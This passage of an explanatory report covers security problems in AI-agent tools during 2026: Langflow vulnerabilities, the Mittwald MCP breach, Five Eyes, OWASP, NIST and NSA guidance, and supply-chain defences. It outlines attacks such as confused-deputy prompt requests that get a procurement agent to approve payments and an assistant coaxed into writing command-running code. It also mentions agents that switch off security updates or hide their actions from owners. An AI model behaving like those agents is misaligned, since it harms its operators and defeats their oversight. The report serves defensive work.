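Version 1.10.1 fixed the July flaw but left automatic login on by default, and it was still on in version 1.12.8, released on October 22. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), IBM describes one of the four flaws in its October bulletin as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". So an operator who had installed every update since July could still have had a problem with automatic login three months later.

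Langflow turned the setting off by default in 1.13.0, also released on October 22. The change can lock out operators who have never used a password unless they prepare their account for one before upgrading. Langflow warns them not to reinstall the program to regain access, because they could permanently lose their workflows. These risks may be one reason the developers kept the old default for so long.

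Operators who put a development tool on the public internet bear some of the blame. But the warning was in a description of one setting in the source code, and operators who accepted the defaults had little reason to read it. Keeping the server off the internet may not have been enough either, because Intruder notes that Langflow was also too permissive about requests from other websites, which could have exposed the administrator's token to those sites.

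### The October flaws

Both critical flaws in IBM's bulletin have severity scores of 9.8, and an attacker needs no account to exploit them. One lets the attacker bypass the login, and the other lets the attacker run code. IBM says attackers can exploit one of the flaws in the bulletin through the list of tools that Langflow offers to other AI applications over MCP. IBM had already described weak login and permission checks in this part of Langflow in *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*.

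The other two flaws require an account. The first, scored 6.5, could expose poorly protected credentials. The second, scored 8.8, involves Langflow's built-in AI assistant, which writes components for users. Someone with a low-privilege account could make the assistant produce a component that runs commands on the server. This is the only one of the four flaws that clearly depends on AI, since the other three could occur in a program without an assistant.

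All four vulnerabilities affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The only fix is to upgrade to 1.13.0, and IBM offers no workaround.

No attacks using the October flaws had been publicly reported by November 3, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), and CISA had not listed the flaws as of October 30. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) describes attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw, but that article appeared on October 18, ten days before the bulletin.

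The lack of reports by November 3 is only mildly reassuring, because IBM had published its bulletin just six days earlier. CISA took four weeks after publication to list the 2025 flaw and 18 days to list the July attack. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already included a module for the login bypass. The module lists the tools a server offers but doesn't run code on it, so it can find vulnerable servers without taking them over.

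It is unclear whether turning off automatic login protects an older server. The module's author tested it with the setting on, and IBM has not said whether servers with the setting off are vulnerable, so operators would be unwise to rely on the setting instead of upgrading. IBM and the author also disagree about which versions are affected. The author gives a narrower range, 1.5.0 to 1.11.4.

Those who upgraded to 1.13.0 soon had to upgrade again, to 1.13.1, to fix a flaw that IBM disclosed on December 3. The flaw has a score of 8.8 and affects every version up to and including 1.13.0. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) explains that Langflow could confuse users' storage with workflows' storage, which let someone with an account read or alter data that wasn't theirs. Because an attacker needs an account, this flaw is less urgent than the October ones for a server with few users.

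### What decoys and sensors record

Security companies learn about attacks partly from honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so almost anyone who connects to one is scanning the internet or attacking. The companies also use sensors that check real servers' traffic for requests that match a known attack.

CrowdSec, a security company, counted 275 internet addresses that tried to exploit a Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, between August 19 and 31, 2026. The flaw affects versions before 1.7.1 and lets a stranger read files on the server, including the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. CrowdSec tells operators to replace this key as well as updating Langflow, because someone may already have copied it.

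The flaw was not on CISA's list at the time, although people were already trying to exploit it. On September 1, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers were also exploiting another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets a stranger run code. Including the July attack, people exploited or tried to exploit at least three Langflow flaws within about a month.

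Counts like CrowdSec's show interest in a flaw but don't measure the harm done. They don't give the number of attackers either, because one attacker can use many addresses and several can share one. Researchers looking for vulnerable servers may send the same requests as criminals. A request that matches the attack also doesn't show that the server was running a version of Langflow old enough for the attack to work. CrowdSec describes the exploitation as limited.

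CrowdSec first saw an attempt on August 19, more than a month after a public scanning tool added a test for the flaw. But CrowdSec's detection rule had been running only since August 3, so it could have missed attempts before then.

In November 2026, social media posts collected by Intruder described an attacker who used the 2025 Langflow flaw to attack a honeypot, a decoy system run by the security company VulnCheck, and tried to get keys for AI providers. A fix had been available for about 19 months, so the attacker presumably expected some servers to still be running the old version. The attack came from an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign in which attackers' agents searched GitHub for leaked credentials. The same people may have been responsible for both, but criminals often rent or share addresses.

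### Mittwald: how stolen sessions opened customers' projects

Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for web agencies that build and maintain them for clients. Its customers manage their sites through a control panel called mStudio. The company's MCP server let them connect an AI assistant to the panel to do some of this work. For account security, Mittwald's *Review Account Sessions and Security* suggests asking the assistant to fetch the account's details, list the active sessions and point out any that look suspicious.

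Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published an account of the attack on November 7. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises it and the company's FAQ. The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on October 21, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer, using test accounts and trying some simple attacks. On October 27 the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

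Mittwald noticed unusual activity on November 4, eight days after the break-in. It locked the attacker's first account, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched the server off. The next day it blocked customers from logging in to mStudio and from connecting directly to their servers. Those services returned on November 7, after outside experts had helped examine the 56 compromised projects. Repeated scans found no other compromised projects.

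The attacker stole session tokens, not passwords. When a customer logs in, the service checks the password and any second factor, then issues a session token. The customer's browser or assistant sends this token with each later request so the customer doesn't have to log in again. The service treats anyone who presents a valid token as the customer, so a thief who has one needs neither the password nor the second factor. The same was true of the GitHub token in the October attack on LiteLLM.

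Each stolen token gave access to every project its owner could open. For an agency, that could include the websites of many clients who had never used an AI assistant.

Mittwald revoked all session tokens, but the attacker could have left another way back in, such as a new login key for a customer's server. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that the company told anyone who had used the MCP server after October 27 to assume the attacker had got in. Those customers should look for keys and users they didn't create, and replace any passwords stored in their projects, including those for databases and email.

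Mittwald says it has found no sign that anyone published customer data, but it tells customers privately whether the attacker opened their files, databases or mailboxes. The number of compromised projects is therefore a poor measure of how much the attacker took. Mittwald had not explained the flaw by November 13, although Meyer had promised a detailed account that week. Other companies have little to fix if the mistake was in Mittwald's own code, but if it was in an open-source MCP library, other services that use the library could have the same flaw without knowing it.

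Attackers struck again the night before November 12, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's own website. The company took the site offline and again shut down mStudio and direct server access as a precaution. It found no intrusion into its internal systems, and customers' websites and mailboxes kept running. By the afternoon of November 13, everything was back except the MCP server, and Mittwald directed customers to its command-line tool instead.

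### Did the attacker use AI?

Mittwald believes the attackers used AI. Meyer based this on the company's logs, in which "only seconds passed" between some steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that Mittwald offered no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it had ruled out ordinary scripts.

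The timing is good evidence of automation, but attackers have used scripts to work at that speed for decades. A script follows steps its author prepared, while an AI agent can read an unexpected result and decide what to try next. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know whether the attacker's next step after a failure fitted the new situation. Even that might not be conclusive, because a person can watch the results and switch between prepared scripts.

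Meyer says that before the break-in the attacker used diversions and disguised the access attempts as normal activity, but a person could have planned this as easily as an agent. AI tools may well have been involved, as they were in other attacks that autumn, but the public evidence shows only that the attacker was fast.

For customers, it makes little practical difference whether a person, a script or an agent uses a stolen token, because the token gives each the same access. KIberblick advises people who connect assistants to other hosting companies to check whether they can restrict the connection to a single project or to read-only access. An agency that restricted each connection to one project would still be vulnerable to a flaw in the host's server, but one stolen token would no longer give access to all of its clients' sites.

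## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026: what governments advise

On May 1, 2026, six government agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, their advice on using AI agents securely. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote it with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The law firm Crowell, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes it as the alliance's first security guidance specifically on agents, after more general AI security guides in 2023 and 2024.

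### The central advice

The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until security practices and standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. A company that followed this advice would choose a slower agent over a faster one if it could undo only the slower agent's mistakes.

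The guidance is inconsistent about how strictly to limit tasks. The introduction tells organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", while the conclusion describes such tasks as a starting point. Many of the detailed recommendations fit the conclusion better. For example, the agencies advise giving agents more independence in stages and requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes critical records. The most sensible reading is that low-risk work is the limit for now and that an organisation can go further as it gathers evidence that its agents are safe, although the agencies don't say how much evidence is enough.

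An agent with too much access isn't safe even if its task is low-risk, as LiteLLM found with its agent platform in October, so an organisation has to limit both the task and the access.

The agencies also suggest considering whether a job needs an agent, since simplifying a repetitive process or dropping it may be safer. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. This is close to the view that agents' security problems are mostly familiar. But the agencies warn that rules designed for human staff don't always work for agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature.

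### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate them with invented examples:

| Category | What it covers | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | People set the agent up insecurely | A support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker takes over its scheduling component, and the attacker reaches billing and refunds |
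| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody intended, or follows an attacker's instructions | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents choose a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back to them |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why an agent acted | Several agents together make a payment error, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it |

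The support agent's problem also occurs in real software, as Trail of Bits later found in OpenClaw.

The procurement example shows how the categories overlap. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.

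An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered dangerous, and through it gains the use of the agent's privileges. The attacker sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. The actions don't trigger an alert because they come from a trusted agent, and the audit logs look legitimate.

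The attacker in this example does not need to hold a payment credential, unlike the attacker who stole LiteLLM's token, so replacing the organisation's keys would not stop the fraud while the compromised tool remained connected.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt the attack. The organisation could narrow the agent's permissions, check them again at every request and require a person to approve payments. Approval alone might not be enough, because the attacker could have altered the contract that the approver checks the payment against. Protecting the logs from tampering wouldn't expose the fraud, because they correctly record that the agent made the payment. Investigators would also need a record of the requests that led to the payment, and the agencies recommend logging prompts and tool calls for reasons like this.

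### What suppliers and users should do

The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build or use agents. It is voluntary. The agencies label each group of recommendations with its main audience. They distinguish developers, who build agents, from vendors, who supply them, and operators, who run them.

The guidance advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, so that other systems can tell agents apart, and to build in points where a person can interrupt the agent. It advises developers and vendors to test agents against attacks, check that outside components come from trusted sources, and restrict agents to approved tools and versions.

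Vendors and operators share responsibility for deploying and running agents. They should introduce an agent gradually, isolate it from other systems, monitor what it does and give it temporary credentials for sensitive actions. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

This division leaves some disputes unsettled. The maintainers of MCP and the companies that use it disagree about who should make connections safe, and the agencies advise both without specifying who must act first. The agencies are clearer that suppliers should make default settings safe. Langflow's automatic login and OpenClaw's disabled sandbox did not meet this standard.

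An appendix lists measures that organisations should have in place before they use any agent, including least privilege, checks on third-party software and short-lived credentials instead of permanent ones. For build pipelines, it mostly refers readers to other frameworks, such as SLSA, which is designed to protect software from tampering before release. Companies would be unwise to treat the appendix as optional, because one that followed only the advice on agents could still keep permanent publishing tokens in its pipeline, like those that attackers stole from LiteLLM and Nx.

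### The OWASP list

OWASP, the group behind the list of MCP risks, released a broader list for agents on December 9, 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name a real incident or attack for six of the ten entries:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent tries to do | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot |
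| Tool misuse | The agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended limits | None named |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Attackers poison components that the agent loads while running | GitHub's MCP server |
| Unexpected code execution | Plain-language text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
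| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects the agent long afterwards | Google's Gemini |
| Insecure communication between agents | Fake messages misdirect groups of agents | None named |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage at each step | None named |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None named |
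| Rogue agents | The agent hides what it is doing or acts against its owner's wishes | Replit's coding agent |

The OWASP list is easier to use for checking a particular design, because it separates attacks that the Five Eyes guidance groups together. The guidance covers in more detail who is responsible for each measure and whether to use an agent at all.

OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. The principle limits what an agent may do without asking, even in systems that least privilege allows it to reach. For example, two email agents could have access to the same mailbox, but one might have to ask its owner before sending anything.

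OWASP's headings can hide the cause of an incident. OWASP lists the Amazon Q incident under tool misuse, but the intruder got in because a build service exposed an overly powerful token. It lists the attack on GitHub's MCP server as a supply-chain problem, whereas the NSA attributes it to users having to give the server blanket access to their repositories. The fix for that would be narrower permissions rather than checks on component suppliers.

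OWASP's new list for agents is finished, and following it is voluntary. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say Microsoft, NVIDIA and AWS already refer to the project's earlier documents. That is evidence of the project's influence, but it doesn't show how many companies follow the new list. The Five Eyes agencies include the new list among their further resources and warn that OWASP's older list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents, a gap the new list was meant to fill.

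### NIST's work on agents

The Five Eyes guidance covers only in outline how a computer system can tell which agent is acting and what it is allowed to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including on how a company should identify its agents and how agents differ from other automated software.

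The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, lists MCP and OAuth among the standards under consideration. It says the project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The first results will therefore help a company manage its own agents, but they won't, for example, help an online shop decide whether to trust a customer's agent.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, by NIST's Galluzzo (2026). It now plans a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and get permission to act. The project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the responses but still includes a request for comments on the project's scope.

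The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US agencies to use the term instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so their newer documents refer to "SI agents". The new name doesn't mean that the documents cover only more powerful systems.

In the meantime, NIST staff have advised companies to fix their existing access controls before adding more agents, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, which summarises an August post, Fisher (2026), *Back to the Future*. Shared passwords and permanent tokens become more dangerous when agents can use them at high speed. The summary also recommends reserving human approval for rare, high-impact steps, because people who have to approve every action soon stop paying attention.

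NIST's other projects are at different stages:

- In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They aren't specific to agents, but stolen tokens were central to the attacks on LiteLLM and Mittwald.
- NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, by October 20 it had released only an outline for predictive AI.
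- A common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, was still a draft in November.

In October, NIST joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The ten practices are voluntary and deal with agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to. They don't cover actions that result from prompt injection, so they address a different problem from most attacks on agentic tools.

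Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents, but victims can't rely on these measures because they are voluntary.

### The NSA's advice on MCP

The Five Eyes guidance doesn't discuss MCP by name, but on May 20 the NSA published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which finds that adoption of the protocol has outpaced its security. Developers can decide whether to require a login, when tokens expire and what to log. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

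The NSA recommends choosing MCP servers that are still maintained and keeping tools for public data separate from those that handle sensitive information. It advises organisations to sandbox the tools, treat their output as untrusted and log every call. It also recommends keeping a list of MCP servers and scanning networks for any that staff have installed without approval. Glow later found that coding agents install abandoned servers, which supports the advice about maintenance and suggests that companies need to apply it to servers chosen by agents as well as by employees.

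Some of the recommendations are harder to follow. The NSA suggests adding cryptographic signatures to messages, but MCP doesn't require them and both ends of a connection have to support them. A company can arrange this more easily between its own systems than with an outside supplier. The NSA also prefers local servers for private data, because less information leaves the organisation. But a malicious local server can do more damage to the user's computer than a remote one, so this advice is safe only if the company also sandboxes the tools, as the NSA recommends.

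The NSA wrote about the November 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 version tightened the login rules and removed sessions, so parts of the advice are out of date. The agency's complaint that logins are optional still applies.

For the wider software supply chain, the Five Eyes agencies refer buyers to CISA's work on software bills of materials, which list a product's components. Such a list would have helped companies find copies of LiteLLM that came with other packages. It wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the malicious releases had the same name as the real ones.

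### Cost, priorities and pressure to move quickly

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance's 30 pages. The firm advises companies to weigh them against other business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk.

The advice is voluntary, but companies may find it costly to follow. Mayer Brown and Crowell both expect it to influence regulation, and Crowell thinks it may also affect what the US government requires of its suppliers. Crowell's example is a proposed contract clause that would make AI suppliers keep their logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Crowell also advises companies to keep records showing how they reduced their risks, which is extra work.

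Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. R Street's *The Rise of AI Agents*, a think-tank study that predates the guidance, cites a worldwide shortage of more than four million cybersecurity workers. It also favours voluntary guidelines for each sector. The Five Eyes guidance is voluntary but general, so a hospital and a software company each have to work out which parts matter most to them.

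The agencies respond to concerns about cost by saying that organisations can use the security frameworks they already have and begin with a few low-risk tasks. This makes it cheaper to start, but someone still has to review logs and approve actions, and that work grows with the number of agents.

The agencies did not rank their recommendations, which makes the guidance's length more of a problem. They list limiting an agent's permissions alongside much more demanding measures, such as making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. They do provide a partial order by calling the measures in the appendix prerequisites. They also tell operators to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, which would show where safeguards are most urgent. A small company would still have to choose among dozens of measures. Replacing permanent credentials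 would be a good place to start, given how the attackers reached LiteLLM, Nx and Cline.

The research company Forrester supports the guidance, but says the agencies' remarks about immature testing methods amount to "a candid admission that general guidance has inherent limits". To address those limits, it recommends its own framework of 39 controls in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*. The list is shorter, but Forrester has a commercial interest in recommending it.

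Forrester also praises the agencies' caution as a contrast to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. But governments are also under pressure to move fast. R Street calls leadership in agents a matter of national importance and points to the Pentagon's 2025 contract to use them in military planning. The guidance begins by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with using them only for low-risk tasks. China faces a similar tension. A week after the Five Eyes guidance, it published a policy that sets safety principles for agents while promoting their rapid adoption.

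CISA considers security part of successful adoption. Shadow AI Watch quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying the agency is "committed to supporting the US's adoption of AI" securely. This is a fair reply where a safeguard takes little time, and a serious breach could delay adoption more than careful preparation would. But the guidance explicitly puts containment before efficiency, so organisations that follow it will sometimes have to deploy agents more slowly or do without them.

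CISA's influence on how the US government balances the two is uncertain. Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) reported in November that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators, who are among the main readers of the May guidance.

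## Technical defences: what each one stops and what it costs

The Five Eyes agencies made many recommendations but left organisations to decide which to adopt first. Some of the most useful controls take little effort. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided every malicious LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework release of 2026. Protecting an agent from planted instructions is much harder, and the strongest methods make the agent less useful.

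### Pinning by hash

A lock file records the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package a program installs, including packages that other packages require. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the hash doesn't match the recorded one.

Pinning a package's version without its hash gives weaker protection. PyPI warns that a common Python command for recording installed packages doesn't produce a proper lock file, because it leaves out the hashes. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old PyPI release, and a project that had pinned only the version might have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson of PyPI, whom Willison quotes, knew of no attack that had used this gap.

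Pinning protected roughly half of LiteLLM installations during the March attack, but LiteLLM's own pipeline hadn't pinned its scanner. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* notes that the pipeline didn't check a hash either.

Agents make such gaps more likely, because skills and MCP servers can fetch packages of their own. In January 2026 SafeDep demonstrated an attack on a script that names a package without fixing its version. When someone reviews the script, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version, the script fetches it, although its own files haven't changed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that no review at that stage could catch the attack, and that pinning the version would prevent it "at almost no cost to the author".

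Pinning creates work for whoever has to keep the versions up to date. Corelight's frozen MCP servers never changed unexpectedly, but they soon lacked important security fixes. Each update also brings back the original risk, because an attacker may have published the newest version that morning.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases that are less than a certain age. By the time the wait ends, someone has usually found a malicious release and the registry has removed it. With a 24-hour wait, a computer can install a malicious release only if it is still available 24 hours after its upload. The main malicious releases of 2026 disappeared long before that:

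| Attack | Exposure window | Time to spare with a 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March, by the company's estimate | 40 minutes | 23 hours 20 minutes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November | 55 minutes | 23 hours 5 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 103 minutes | 22 hours 17 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March, by PyPI's estimate | 152 minutes | 21 hours 28 minutes |
| Telnyx, March | 222 minutes | 20 hours 18 minutes |

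Telnyx is another Python package that attackers poisoned after the Trivy breach. The table includes both estimates for LiteLLM's March releases because the company's estimate of 40 minutes is probably too short. Waiting a day before installing would have been enough under either estimate.

A one-day wait would also have stopped the Nx and Cline attacks, but not the Amazon Q attack, whose malicious version was current for about 31 hours. A three-day wait would have stopped that one too, provided the code editor could delay extension updates. Even a week would have done little against the copied Paperclip skills, which were malicious for 22 days. They were also harmless for their first six days, so a short wait that started when they first appeared would have ended before they turned malicious.

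Older attacks mostly followed the same pattern. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the developer William Woodruff examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks and estimated that a week's wait would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 per cent. Andrew Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) gives the underlying count: eight of the ten had windows of under a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, which found that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

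These samples probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because they include only attacks that people discovered and reported widely. Attackers can also write malware that stays inactive until the usual wait is over. GitHub says a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. However, a wait would have stopped LiteLLM's October release, which came from a compromised pipeline. Whether a wait works depends on how soon someone notices the malware, wherever it was built.

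A waiting period for updates takes little effort to set up, but few projects had set one up before it became a default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 adopted its waiting period. Of the package types for which projects kept a wait, 97.2 per cent had one general delay, most often seven days. Each of the separate settings for major, minor and patch updates was used for fewer than 10 per cent. One project misspelled the setting's name, so its wait had no effect.

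The study measured how people configure the wait and didn't test whether it prevents infections. Its findings support a simple default, because in 43 of the 75 cases where security was a project's only motive, a warning from a checking tool had prompted the change. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default wait for ordinary Dependabot updates.

That default covers only the updates Dependabot proposes. A developer who installs a package by hand can still get a release that is minutes old, so PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine. Version 26.1 of pip, Python's standard installer, added a convenient setting for this. A company that uses several programming languages has more work because the same setting has many names. Nesbitt found at least ten.

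#### Urgent patches

A waiting period delays security fixes as well as malware, and delaying fixes may be getting more dangerous. LiteLLM warns that a public patch can now give attackers with AI agents "an immediate blueprint" for exploiting the flaw it fixes.

Dependabot and Renovate, a similar program, exempt security updates from the wait by default. A developer can also override the wait for a particular version. But the programs can make an automatic exception only if a release is identified as fixing a security flaw. Anomaly described its fix for OpenCode as routine maintenance and published no advisory, so an automatic exception would probably not have applied.

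Attackers may also try to use the exception. In the comments on Brockmeier's article, one reader pointed out that if a maintainer can trigger an immediate upgrade, a malicious maintainer can too. Another reader thought an attacker might avoid attaching a vulnerability report to a poisoned release because it would attract attention. The exception is safest when someone other than the package's publisher confirms that the fix is urgent.

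The harm from a short delay in installing a security fix depends on how exposed the software is. LiteLLM fixed its login flaw CVE-2026-59822 in April 2026 and Wiz saw attacks in July, so a user who installed the fix three days late would still have been safe by a wide margin. But attackers have repeatedly used Langflow's flaws soon after disclosure, so the operator of a Langflow server open to the internet should install security fixes at once, or take the server off the internet until it has checked them.

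#### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

Cal Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting to install a new release works only because other people install it first and get hacked, making them "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone who waits. If everyone waited, the malware might go unnoticed until they all installed it at the same time.

The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection, because McMahon found the malware after it crashed his machine. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests that the malware might otherwise have gone unnoticed "for days or weeks".

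Woodruff answers that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware quickly and can do so without victims. Other attacks in 2026 support this. Endor Labs detected each malicious Agent Framework release within three minutes, and StepSecurity flagged the unauthorised Cline release within 14 minutes. PyPI can also act automatically when enough trusted researchers report a package, as it did with Telnyx. Waiting therefore depends much less on early victims than Paterson suggests, at least for popular packages that several companies scan, but there may be nobody checking a little-used skill or MCP server.

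Paterson would prefer the registry to hold each new release for a few days before offering it to anyone. Scanners could examine it in the meantime, and the delay would also protect users who had never heard of cooldowns. The registry could also notify a project's maintainers of the coming release. Someone used a stolen token to publish a Cline release at 3:26 in the morning. A notice and a day's delay would probably have stopped it.

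Debian, a version of Linux, already holds most packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. A developer who maintains several packages that depend on one another might have to wait for each in turn. As of April 2026, PyPI had not announced plans for a queue, so users who want a delay have to set their own.

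### Trusted publishing and signed records

Trusted publishing removes the need for a permanent publishing token like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. A project's maintainers tell the registry which pipeline may publish its releases. When that pipeline runs, the service hosting it, such as GitHub, issues a signed statement identifying the pipeline. The registry checks the statement and issues a publishing token that soon expires.

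Short-lived publishing credentials take little work to set up, but PyPI supports them only for certain hosts, including GitHub and GitLab. A project also has to turn off its old tokens. Cline had set up short-lived credentials, but a thief could still publish with an old token.

Trusted publishing stops only attacks that use stolen publishing tokens, although Mozilla.ai's article says it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". LiteLLM adopted it after March as part of a wider rebuild, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The company also separated testing from publishing, signed its Docker images and prevented anyone from replacing the image behind an existing version number. None of these measures prevented an attacker from taking over the new pipeline in October and using it to publish a new version.

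Signed records of origin let a user's installer check that a file matches its record and came from the expected pipeline. This would expose direct uploads like those at Nx, Cline and LiteLLM in March. But installers and registries have to reject packages without a record, because otherwise a missing record is only a clue for investigators.

A valid record doesn't help when the attacker controls the legitimate pipeline, as at LiteLLM in October. The signature correctly identified the builder, but the attacker had made the builder fetch malicious source code. A more detailed record could also list the source repository, and an installer could reject a source it didn't recognise. That would have exposed this attack, but not one in which the attacker changed the code in the usual repository.

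Protected approvals partly close this gap by requiring a second person to approve a release or pipeline change. PyPI recommends them for projects that publish from GitHub. At LiteLLM, Wang reported, they worked until the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. An approval rule can't stop an account that can remove it, so the owner's account needs stronger protection than the accounts that make releases. A company could avoid using the owner's account for daily work and require a physical key for every change to the rules.

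Approvals take time, and LiteLLM loosened its approval rules when it needed to publish more often. A project should plan an emergency procedure in advance, because otherwise people are likely to weaken the rules when they are busiest.

### Limiting and hiding credentials

A narrow token permits only a few actions, and a short-lived token expires soon after it is issued. Both reduce the damage from a theft but don't prevent it. Someone has to decide what access each agent needs, and an agent with too little will fail partway through some tasks.

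Expiry is less useful when an attacker can keep collecting new tokens, as the Agent Framework malware tried to do. Tying each token to a secret key prevents a thief who has copied only the token from using it. Standards for this already exist, as do standards for restricting a token to one service and for recording who passed a task to whom (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Agentic AI*). But these protections are optional in the protocols that connect agents, so neither side can rely on the other to use them. Tying tokens to a key also fails if malware can use the key, so some designs keep the key in separate hardware.

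A credential broker keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. To open a pull request, for example, the agent sends the request to the broker, which checks whether the agent is allowed to do this, adds the GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub. Because the agent never holds the token, planted text can't make the agent reveal it, and malware that copies the agent's files won't find it there.

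An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the broker, so the broker has to limit what it will do. AI gateways already work this way for model keys. LiteLLM says its gateway can track who started each request to a shared agent and apply that person's permissions and spending limit. A spending limit would reduce the losses from LLMjacking, since a thief with a stolen login could run models only until the budget ran out.

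The drawback is that a broker keeps everyone's keys in one place. LiteLLM is one broker that attackers wanted to control. A company that installs a broker trades many small risks for a large one. This is usually a good trade if a skilled team maintains the broker and keeps it off the public internet, but a poor one if nobody looks after it.

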